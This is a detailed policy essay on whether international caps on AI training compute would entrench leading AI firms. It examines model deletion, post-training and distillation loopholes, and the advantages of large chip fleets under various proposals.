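Governments have agreed before to give up weapons they already owned. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, the largest warships of the time. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits that required each to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both treaties as precedents for setting a threshold below what countries already have, but their own draft applies its threshold only to new training.

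A US regulator has also ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a settlement requiring Everalbum, the developer of a photo storage app, to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had built with its users' photos. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them. But the FTC was punishing conduct it considered unlawful, and the models were minor assets compared with a frontier system. A government that wanted to remove lawfully trained models would probably need a new statute.

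It would also need a way to convince rivals that the models had been deleted. The FTC could accept Everalbum's sworn statement that it had complied, because the company would face an American court if it lied. China would have no such legal power over an American developer, nor would the United States over a Chinese one. Deleting a model is also harder to verify than scrapping a battleship, which other navies can watch being broken up. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training leaves checkpoints and many copies on different chips, and a developer could try to extract another copy in secret. He calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

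How thoroughly deletion must be verified depends on its purpose. A state that fears a dangerous model needs to know that every copy is gone. Removing a commercial advantage requires much less certainty, because a company couldn't sell access to a model it claimed to have destroyed without customers, competitors and staff noticing. The company could still use a hidden copy for its own research, or its government could keep one for military work, so the leading states would retain more of their advantage than the leading firms. Firms in countries with strong courts would mostly comply, but governments would be slower to delete their own copies while they suspected that others had kept theirs.

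Deleting existing models that exceed MIRI's cap would deprive users of every model that was near the frontier in 2025 or later. Any business that relied on one would have to rebuild its products around a model trained with at most 10^24 FLOP, and with a research ban, it could not expect anything better to replace it. Aguirre's much higher threshold would avoid most of this disruption.

Deleting a model does not work once its weights are public. DeepSeek could remove R1 from its own servers, and OpenAI could remove gpt-oss-120B, but neither company can delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

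### Retirement dates and limits on use

A softer rule would let owners run above-cap models until a fixed date, perhaps five years after the cap begins. Users would have time to prepare, and newcomers would know when the strongest competing models had to leave the market.

The right retirement date again depends on g. If algorithms improve threefold a year, models trained at the cap will match Grok 4 after 5.7 years. Retiring Grok 4 then would barely affect users, but it would also do little for newcomers, who would already have caught up. An earlier date would help newcomers more but leave users with worse models for a while. Under a research ban, no new model would ever match the old ones, so the old models would still be far better than anything new when they had to be retired. Their owners and users would have strong reason to lobby for an extension. Barnett expects society to become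 more dependent on AI as systems improve, and he sees that dependence as an obstacle to restraint.

The hardwired pause could make it easier or harder to retire existing models. Holliday says the inference-only chips could run only approved models, so a regulator might retire a model by letting its approval expire. But in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the same research group also suggest chips with an approved model's weights built into the circuits. They expect such chips to become more attractive when new models arrive less often. A company that had filled its data centres with these chips would have to discard them to retire the model.

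Governments could ration the old models instead of withdrawing them, for instance by limiting how many chips each owner may use to run them. This would be easier to enforce than deletion, because serving millions of customers takes large data centres. MIRI's draft would already put these data centres under inspection and allow the technical body to restrict how fast chips run, though only to make sure nobody is using them for forbidden training. Large cloud companies would have little choice but to comply. However, inspectors would need to know which model each chip was running, and customers with sensitive data might object.

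If a quota limited the use of existing models, users would face queues or higher prices, and access would tend to go to whoever could pay the most. That could undermine the purpose of the limit. If several incumbents currently compete on price, a quota on all of them might raise their profits, as production quotas sometimes do for farmers or oil exporters. Newcomers could at least sell to customers who could no longer afford the existing models.

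Rationing would affect open-weight models only where companies run them at scale. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but that a few chips can run it. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored. Together these have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a top open-weight model, which takes up about one terabyte.

### Paying the owners

Compensation could make any of these rules easier for owners to accept. Scher and colleagues consider it for hardware, citing the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which lets the government take private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation. They suggest that governments might buy chips outright or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored buildings. They propose no payment for models because their draft lets existing models stay in use.

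A model is much harder to price than a chip. At MIRI's rough figure of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, the computation for a training run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $500 million. The owner would want compensation for the model's expected income, which could be far larger. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, cites press reports that Anthropic is seeking a stock market valuation near $2 trillion and has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. Much of that valuation must rest on models the company hasn't trained yet. The cap would prevent those models whether or not the old ones stayed in use, so a government would have to decide whether it owed anything for them.

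A generous payment would make owners more willing to comply, but users would still lose the models and, as taxpayers, would help fund the payment. Incumbents could spend the money on chips and staff, and so keep their lead without their old models. Paying for open-weight models would achieve almost nothing, because a payment to DeepSeek, for example, would not recover the copies of R1 already downloaded. A ban on using R1 would most affect the companies that had built products on it.

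If governments withdrew only closed models, the strongest AI left in general use would be open-weight models. Many newcomers would benefit because they could run those models without paying a rival for access. It would suit governments worried about catastrophe much less, because they would have withdrawn the models whose owners they could supervise and left the ones anyone can modify in private.

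## How owners of strong base models keep improving under a pretraining cap

The formula for catch-up time treats an old model as fixed, but developers keep working on their models after pretraining ends. A law that limits only pretraining lets them keep working on the strong base models they already own.

### From base model to finished product

A base model predicts how a text continues, so it may respond to a question with three more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Fine-tuning on good example answers teaches it to reply. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This works best in mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers and nobody has to write out the solutions.

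Developers can also get better results without changing the model's parameters. They can let the model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, take the most common of several answers, or connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. If the model lacks knowledge, they can continue training it on new text with the same method as in pretraining, but that takes more compute. At six operations per parameter per token, 10^23 FLOP would cover about 450 billion tokens for a model with the 37 billion active parameters of DeepSeek's V3, or about 3 percent of the number of tokens V3 was originally trained on.

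In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers describe training R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning alone to the V3 base model, with no fine-tuning on examples. For each question, they sampled 16 answers, scored them for correctness and format, and compared each score with the group's average. The model's single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American secondary school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7 percent with no further training. The model's solutions grew much longer during training, and accuracy jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum length.

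This training took little compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put it at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 percent of V3's pretraining compute. That share of V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly over MIRI's limit for post-training. But chips usually do fewer operations per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because they spend much of the time generating text. DeepSeek's training settings suggest a lower figure. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million answers, and if those averaged 10,000 tokens, generating them and learning from them took roughly 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft would therefore probably allow a run like R1-Zero's on a model of V3's size.

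A base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take more compute to improve than V3. If its developer had increased parameters and data in equal proportion, it would have about 12 times as many parameters as V3 and need about 12 times as much compute per token. The same reinforcement learning would then take at least 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice MIRI's limit.

OpenAI relied heavily on post-training for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that new reasoning methods then let them cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer that would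 have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result for $22 million. The tenfold figure is rough because it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

GPT-4.5 also shows that a large base model is not enough. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the experiments would have taken too much time and compute while rivals were catching up. A cap would ease that time pressure. If nobody could train a larger model, the owner of a neglected base model could spend years learning how to improve it, provided the law allowed the additional training.

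### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. They often test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement learning reliably improves pass@1. If the base model matches the trained model when both get many attempts, the training has mostly made existing abilities more dependable.

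*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concludes that all the reasoning paths of models trained with reinforcement learning already existed in their base models. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identifies 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning for Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

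Other experiments are hard to explain this way. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model could not fully solve any puzzle in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 puzzles, it solved all 100 test puzzles. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the model improves at small steps it can already perform, then combines them into solutions the base model never produced. Such findings are in the minority so far. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, classifies about two-thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it cites as mainly reporting better pass@1, and about a third as reporting a wider range of solvable problems.

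The dispute matters for entrenchment because it is about how long an owner can keep improving an old base. If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base already has, the improvements eventually run out, but the incumbent would stop at a higher level than a newcomer whose smaller base has less to draw out. If reinforcement learning can build new abilities, there may be no obvious stopping point for either firm, and the legal limit on post-training matters much more than the age of the base.

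Customers may not care which account is right. Someone who asks a legal question once gets little benefit from a model that would answer correctly on its fortieth try, but a programmer with an automatic test can let the model try forty times and keep the version that works. To serve that programmer, a model owner with plenty of chips can replace some reinforcement learning with inference. Neither a pretraining cap nor MIRI's draft restricts inference.

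### How much a better base helps

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance grows with reinforcement learning. They fitted a curve of this form:

P(C) = P0 + (A − P0) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

P(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C units of compute, P0 is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run and could closely predict the second half.

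The ceiling depends partly on the model and partly on the training technique. Meta's Llama 4 Scout overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and was on track for a much higher ceiling. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A newcomer with a good training recipe could therefore partly make up for a weaker base model, although MIRI's draft would allow only approved techniques in larger runs.

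Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the base model more directly in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them on lines of possible moves, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only if it played every move of the solution correctly. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, models that predicted human games better after pretraining also solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two abilities strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of reinforcement learning grew. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster.

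Their formula adds a starting level, set by the quality of pretraining, to a fixed gain for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Suppose a strong base model scores 60 percent and gains 8 points per tenfold increase, while a weak one scores 40 percent and gains 5. If both firms use a hundred times more reinforcement learning compute, the scores rise to 76 and 50 percent, and the gap widens from 20 points to 26.

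The formula applies only while scores are still climbing steadily, and chess models are very different from commercial products. But the researchers found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics, using 14 versions pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn more from the same compute and data, but that the benefits of size diminish. A base model trained with 500 times as much compute should keep an advantage, though one less than 500 times as large.

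The chess experiments support both sides of the dispute about new abilities. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out a correct move that the model had given less than a 5 percent probability, but it also reinforced wrong moves.

### Distillation in both directions

Developers can also pass abilities from one model (the teacher) to another (the student) by distillation. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers, which often include its working. DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), distillation gave better results than applying the same reinforcement learning to the small models directly. Students with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in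 mathematics and coding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes evidence that distillation from a stronger teacher increases the number of problems a student can solve when allowed many attempts, which reinforcement learning often fails to do.

Distillation can therefore close a good part of the gap on problems with checkable answers. But o1-mini was the small, cheap version of OpenAI's o1, so beating it did not make the students as good as the best models of the time. Under MIRI's cap, students would also start from weaker base models. The cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow about 5 trillion training tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model and 2.4 trillion for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with the 14.8 trillion used for V3.

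An incumbent can use its above-cap model to write training data for a new model under the cap. The new model would be cheaper to run than the old one, and probably better than anything a newcomer could train with the same compute on ordinary data. If a law made owners retire their above-cap models after five years, they could use that time to transfer as much capability as possible to models they could keep.

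Whether distillation is legal depends on whether the law counts the teacher's compute. Aguirre's accounting does, so it would rule out a student of any teacher already at the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues measures the student's own training run and does not mention a teacher. Inspectors could still refuse a run above 10^22 FLOP under that draft, because they would see all its training data and the approved list covers methods of generating data.

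A newcomer can also distill an incumbent's model if it can collect enough of its answers. The owner may forbid this in its terms of service, close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or show customers only the model's final answer and not its reasoning. A cap would give owners more reason to enforce these rules, because an old model would stay valuable for longer. It would also give newcomers more time to get around them, since the best model to copy would no longer change every few months. Open-weight models such as R1 avoid the access problem. Even with full access, a firm that relied only on distillation would find it hard to get ahead of the model it was copying.

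### Three rules for the same two firms

Suppose a pretraining cap of 10^24 FLOP takes effect, but developers are allowed to keep using their old models. One firm owns a base model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and another must train a new one within the cap.

| | Cap on pretraining only | Cap on all training, base included | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's further training of its old base | Unlimited | None | Up to 10^23 FLOP per run |
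| Newcomer's own model | 10^24 for the base, then unlimited post-training | 10^24 in total | 10^24 for the base, then up to 10^23 per run |
| Prompts, tools and longer reasoning | Unlimited for both | Unlimited for both | Unlimited for both |
| New model taught by the incumbent's old one | Allowed | Allowed, unless the teacher's compute counts | Allowed if inspectors accept the data |

The objection's second premise, that owners can keep improving above-cap models, is fully true if the law limits only pretraining. The incumbent and the newcomer can then both spend whatever they like on reinforcement learning, but the incumbent has the better base model and probably gains more from each increase in spending. The newcomer could try to outspend the incumbent, but the incumbent would be free to spend more too.

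Such a law would also be easy to evade. A developer could pretrain a model up to the limit, then continue the same kind of training on more text and call it post-training. Newcomers and incumbents could both do this. Because a loosely worded pretraining cap would hardly limit training, it might not entrench anyone.

Under a cap on total training compute, the owner of a strong base model mostly could not keep improving it. The incumbent's base has already used 500 times the allowance, so the firm could not legally change its parameters at all. It could write better prompts and add tools, but so could the newcomer. The newcomer could also replace its model whenever better algorithms became available, though each model's training, including post-training, would have to fit within 10^24 FLOP. In Shen and colleagues' extrapolation from their chess results, the best share of compute for reinforcement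 learning was between 20 and 28 percent. That would leave about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the base, if a pattern simulated for budgets up to 10^21 FLOP still held at a thousand times that scale.

A cap on total training compute prevents further training only for models that have already reached it. Under Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, this incumbent could still double the compute used to train its model. Such a cap also needs careful wording. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative compute" used to train a model, but Caputo thinks regulators might have to interpret that phrase quite broadly to cover the source of a reasoning model's abilities.

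MIRI's draft allows both firms 10^23 FLOP for each post-training run, which is a tenth of the newcomer's base compute and one five-thousandth of the incumbent's. If developers scale parameters and data equally, the newcomer's model has about one twenty-second as many parameters, so it can train on about 22 times as many tokens with the same compute. That may not offset its weaker base. In the chess experiments, models with better pretraining performed better when the researchers gave each model equal FLOP rather than equal tokens. But those models often received about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining, and one five-thousandth might be too little for the incumbent's better base to show its full advantage.

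### Adding up small runs

The draft's limit applies to "any post-training run", but neither its definitions nor its article on training specifies whether successive runs on the same model count together. A developer would lose little by splitting a long run into shorter ones, because it can save the model at the end of each run and start the next from there. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that when training was restarted after progress seemed to have stopped, another 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30 to 40.8 percent.

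Inspectors could stop a long chain of runs by refusing approval, and the draft also restricts research into training methods designed to evade its thresholds. But runs just under 10^22 FLOP need no approval. An owner could do about one such run a week on 16 unmonitored H100s, or about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year. Sixteen chips could not easily retrain a model as large as Grok 4, but they could do substantial further training on a newcomer's smaller model.

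If inspectors did allow long chains, newcomers might gain more than incumbents. Suppose each firm completes one 10^23 FLOP run a month for ten years, adding 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At MIRI's estimate of $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, this would cost about $12 million, which many start-ups could raise. The newcomer's total would grow from 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, while the incumbent's would barely change in proportion. The ratio of the incumbent's total to the newcomer's would fall from 500 to about 40.

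The same is true of reinforcement learning if its benefits depend on tenfold increases in compute. Assume the incumbent had already spent 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning before the cap. Ten years of monthly runs would slightly more than double that total, which is about a third of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The newcomer would go from one run to 120, or about two tenfold increases. It might reach the limit of what its weaker base model allows before then, and could then use the remaining runs to train on more text.

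This gap in the rules would let developers build new models well above 10^24 FLOP, so governments would have good reason to close it. They could give each base model and everything derived from it a single allowance, and count all training since the agreement began against it. If each copy had its own allowance, an owner could evade the cap by training ten copies on ten subjects and sending each question to the right one. A single allowance would make the cap harder to evade, but it would also keep the newcomer's total near 10^24 FLOP and the ratio near 500.

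Under MIRI's draft, then, the second premise matters most for an incumbent that has done little post-training when the agreement starts. One permitted run could give its model a gain like the one DeepSeek got from V3, if the base were small enough for 10^23 FLOP to make a large difference. A developer that expected the agreement would probably finish its post-training beforehand too. If it had already used 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning, another 10^23 would add only 1 percent. Its model would improve very little afterwards, but a newcomer would have to catch up with a model that had received far more post-training than the agreement allowed.

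## What large chip holdings buy when each training run is capped

Aguirre's plan and MIRI's draft both limit the compute used for a single run or model, but not how many models a firm may train. A firm with more chips can therefore still do more research and serve more customers than its rivals. The value of that advantage depends on how high the cap is and whether the extra research produces anything a smaller firm couldn't get more cheaply.

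### A limit per run or a limit per firm

Arms control treaties have limited both the size of individual tests and the size of whole arsenals. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for their thresholds, capped each American or Soviet underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons but did not limit the number of tests. The START treaty capped totals, allowing each side to deploy at most 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. A cap on each training run works like the 1974 treaty, because it does not limit the number of runs. A total cap would limit the combined compute of all a firm's training runs over a period such as a year.

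When each training run is capped, a firm can use its spare chips to test ideas in small experiments, train many full-size models and keep the best, generate training data with existing models, or sell more inference. It can also run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments, which can do some of the work of research staff.

One provision in MIRI's draft makes the two kinds of cap harder to distinguish. Its definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters". Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how strongly the model adjusts to each batch of data, and a search trains many models with different settings to find out which work best. Under a strict reading, a search made up of 100 runs, each at the limit, would count as a single run at 100 times the limit. But a firm could describe the same 100 runs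 as separate projects, and the definition includes no test that inspectors could use to tell a search from separate projects.

### A million chips against ten thousand

Suppose one firm has a million H100s and another has ten thousand, all working at 40 percent of peak speed. Both sizes are realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's frontier AI laboratory used computing power equal to about a million H100s at the end of 2025, and OpenAI about 1.7 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in the year to September 2025. At $1.50 to $3 an hour per chip, that would be enough to rent between 5,000 and 11,000 H100s for the whole year.

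| | 1,000,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a run of 10^24 FLOP | 42 minutes | 3 days |
| Such runs in a year | 12,500 | 125 |
| Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP | 29 days | 8 years |
| Such runs in a year | 12 | None |

At this speed, the smaller firm's ten thousand H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so it can train at the limit only if the cap is around that level or lower. Under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, a run at the limit would take the firm about eight years, and its chips would be obsolete long before the run ended. It could rent a bigger cluster for one attempt, but that would cost about a billion dollars, roughly seven times MiniMax's research computing bill for the year.

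MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that the smaller firm can train a model at the legal limit every three days, but the larger firm can still do 100 times as many training runs.

Those extra attempts are worth less than the ratio implies. Suppose the quality of runs is normally distributed. On average, the best of 125 runs would then be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 12,500 about 3.9, so the additional 12,375 runs would add only about half as much as the first 125.

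The practical size of that gap depends on how much training runs vary. If one standard deviation were a 1.5-fold difference in effective compute, the larger firm's best model would be about 1.7 times ahead. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the smaller firm would need six months to catch up. If one standard deviation were only a 1.1-fold difference, it would need about six weeks. Both are much shorter than the 5.7 years it would need to match Grok 4 at that rate.

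The example simplifies a good deal. No developer would spread a 10^24 run over a million chips, because the chips would spend much of the 42 minutes waiting for one another. It would instead do a hundred three-day runs side by side and complete the same number of runs in a year. The calculation also assumes that both firms use every chip for training, leaving none to serve customers. It treats each run as an independent draw, although models that share a team, code and data would probably vary less. It also assumes that a firm can identify its best model perfectly, but some of the top test scores would be due to luck.

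These assumptions mostly overstate the larger firm's advantage, but leaving out learning from one round to the next understates it. Both firms have time for about 125 three-day rounds a year, but the larger one can test 100 ideas at full size in each round while the smaller tests one. If each round builds on the best result of the last, the gains accumulate, and the gap could grow well beyond 1.3 standard deviations. The smaller firm's best response is to shrink its experiments, since it could do 100 runs of 10^22 FLOP in the same three days.

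MIRI's draft would also slow the larger firm by requiring inspectors to approve each run, which the table doesn't account for. At 12,500 runs a year, they would have to review 34 a day at that one company, so their time could easily limit the number of runs before the company's chip supply did. The research ban would also stop a firm from testing many of the ideas it most wanted to test.

### Data and customers

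Large fleets can also generate more training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of what training on it takes. A model with 37 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's V3, would therefore need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to generate as many tokens as V3 was trained on. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train. With chips running at 10 percent of peak speed, the larger firm would finish in about three hours and the smaller one in 13 days. A 13-day wait isn't much of a barrier, but the larger firm could generate ten times as much text and keep only the best tenth.

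Under MIRI's draft, this work doesn't count as training. Under Aguirre's accounting, it would count toward the new model's total, but it would use only about a thousandth of the allowance.

Serving customers may be the more valuable use. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company also told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Such a firm can turn additional chips into sales almost directly, and a cap on training would free some chips for serving customers. Without a cap, large fleets also bring in sales, but a smaller rival can respond by training a larger model.

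### Experiments already cost more than final runs

Developers spend far more on the work surrounding a final training run than on the run itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the runs that produced released models.

The $5 billion comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure was spread over several years, and Epoch AI took it to mean that OpenAI incurred $2 billion in 2024. The documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates training from research. Epoch AI also estimated the cost of each released model. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, which it assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s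 for 90 to 165 days.

Denain and Wu found much the same pattern at two smaller Chinese firms that had to disclose their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's research computing budget and 12.3 percent of the $216 million that Z.ai spent. Much of MiniMax's share went to training Hailuo, its family of video models. Excluding those runs lowers the share to about 12 percent. That figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

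The rest of the money went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that the firms never released. These are shares of spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

More recent figures are less detailed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was on course to spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025. Tom's Hardware calculates from Anthropic's prospectus that at least 66 percent of the company's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of its models. The prospectus doesn't separate experiments from final runs, so it doesn't show whether the one-tenth pattern has lasted.

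A cap on the size of each training run would leave nearly all of this spending legal. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost $1 million. At that price, OpenAI's 2024 research budget would pay for 5,000 runs and MiniMax's for about 140.

Some of what the leaders learn this way reaches their followers. Denain and Wu point out that a firm behind the frontier can read papers, hear rumours, train on a leading model's answers or find out that something is possible, and so skip the leaders' failed experiments. If so, followers should spend a larger share of their budget on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

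### Whether small experiments are enough

If small experiments predict the results of large runs well, ten thousand chips may be enough. The smaller firm can test ideas at a hundredth of full size, then train the best one at full size, and lose little by doing so. But a firm that can test every idea at full size has a real advantage if small experiments are poor predictors.

Scaling laws let developers forecast overall performance fairly well. The reinforcement learning curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted also held up, though they extrapolated it only by a factor of two. Choosing between ideas for better algorithms is harder, because the gains depend so much on the size of the run. An idea that fails in a small test may be valuable in a large one. Companies would hardly spend billions on small tests if they were useless, but the tests may well miss some of the best ideas.

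A low cap makes it easier for every developer to find out which ideas work at full size. GPT-4.5 cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so OpenAI could not have tried each idea at that scale. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, a full-size test costs about $1 million. The larger firm could stop extrapolating from small experiments, while the smaller one would extrapolate from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP and test the most promising ideas at full size. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, even a firm with a million chips gets only 12 full-size attempts a year and has to rely on small experiments for its other ideas.

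### Limiting total research compute

The direct remedy is to cap the compute each firm may use for research as well as the size of its training runs. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group best known for its scenario AI 2027, lists limits on research compute among many possible ways to slow AI development. The group says these limits could be absolute amounts or percentages.

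A limit on research compute would help the smaller firm in this example only if it were an absolute amount. If every firm could use 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP a year for research, both firms could do 120 at-cap runs under MIRI's threshold, and the larger firm's extra chips would not give it more attempts. If every firm could use a tenth of its own chips, the larger firm could still do 100 times as many runs.

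Under an absolute limit, the larger firm could use about 99 percent of its computing power only to serve customers, and its safety research would also shrink unless the law exempted it. A company could split itself into ten companies, each with its own allowance, so regulators would need rules about common ownership. They would also have to count rented chips. Anthropic, for instance, buys computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Amazon and Google are also investors in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*.

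A limit on total research compute would be harder to enforce than a cap on each training run, because inspectors would have to count the small experiments that a per-run cap lets them ignore. They would also have to distinguish research from ordinary inference, which is difficult because generating training data uses chips in much the same way as answering customers' queries.

### Minimum shares for customers and published safety research

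The AI Futures Project recommends requiring frontier companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, with the code and results published. That would leave at most 5 percent for private work on more capable models. The proposal is meant to lower the risk of human extinction by slowing AI research, and it doesn't depend on a training cap. Combined with a cap, it would reduce what a company could do with a large chip fleet.

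Because the minimums are percentages, they preserve the ratio between any two firms they cover. The larger firm in the example would keep 50,000 chips for private research and the smaller one 500. The smaller firm would gain on the larger one only if the law exempted it, which it might, since the proposal is aimed at frontier companies. The smaller firm would then have 10,000 chips to the larger firm's 50,000. Under MIRI's cap, the larger firm could do about 625 runs a year at the limit and the smaller firm 125, and the gap between their best models would fall from 1.3 standard deviations to about 0.5. Under Aguirre's cap, the larger firm would need 19 months for one run at the limit, so the minimums would constrain it more than the cap did.

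Publication would narrow the gap further. A company that used its safety allocation to make its models more capable would fund the work alone but share the benefit with every competitor. The AI Futures Project expects safety research to produce some capability gains anyway. In its modelling, these gains equal those from spending another 5 percent of compute directly on capabilities, and under these rules much of that progress would be public.

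A company could get around the customer minimum by, for example, selling inference to a friendly firm that used it to generate training data and sent the data back. The proposal would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data, and would place auditors inside them with the same access as a privileged employee. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raise it only if the published work proved useful. Researchers could withhold code that revealed a model's architecture, although withholding more would reduce what their rivals learned.

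The change would be large for some companies. Tom's Hardware estimates that paying customers and free users together accounted for at most about a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic would have to double the share that goes to customers. Users would probably get lower prices and shorter waits, but a newcomer trying to sell a weaker model would face incumbents legally required to sell more access to their own models.

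The minimums also have drawbacks for safety and for the United States. With a constant percentage, most of the extra time comes while AI systems are still fairly weak, and the AI Futures Project would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater. If only American firms had to comply, Chinese developers would gain on them. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped altogether.

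Another option in the same proposal may do more for newcomers. It would let companies use AI systems for research only if those systems had finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then often have access to a model before its own developer could use it for research. A newcomer could rent the same AI research assistants that the incumbent uses, though it couldn't afford to run as many.

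### Publishing all AI research

AI 2040, the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, goes much further. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR, the rule is roughly that anyone may see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and may run the same experiments. The weights and customer data stay secret.

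This would remove much of the advantage from extra attempts under a low cap. If the best of 12,500 runs was better because of its recipe, the smaller firm could read the recipe and train its own version in three days. It would miss only the gains that came from luck or secret data. Under a cap of 10^27, the smaller firm would need eight years to follow the recipe, so the recipe would be far less useful unless the firm could rent more chips or get public computing time.

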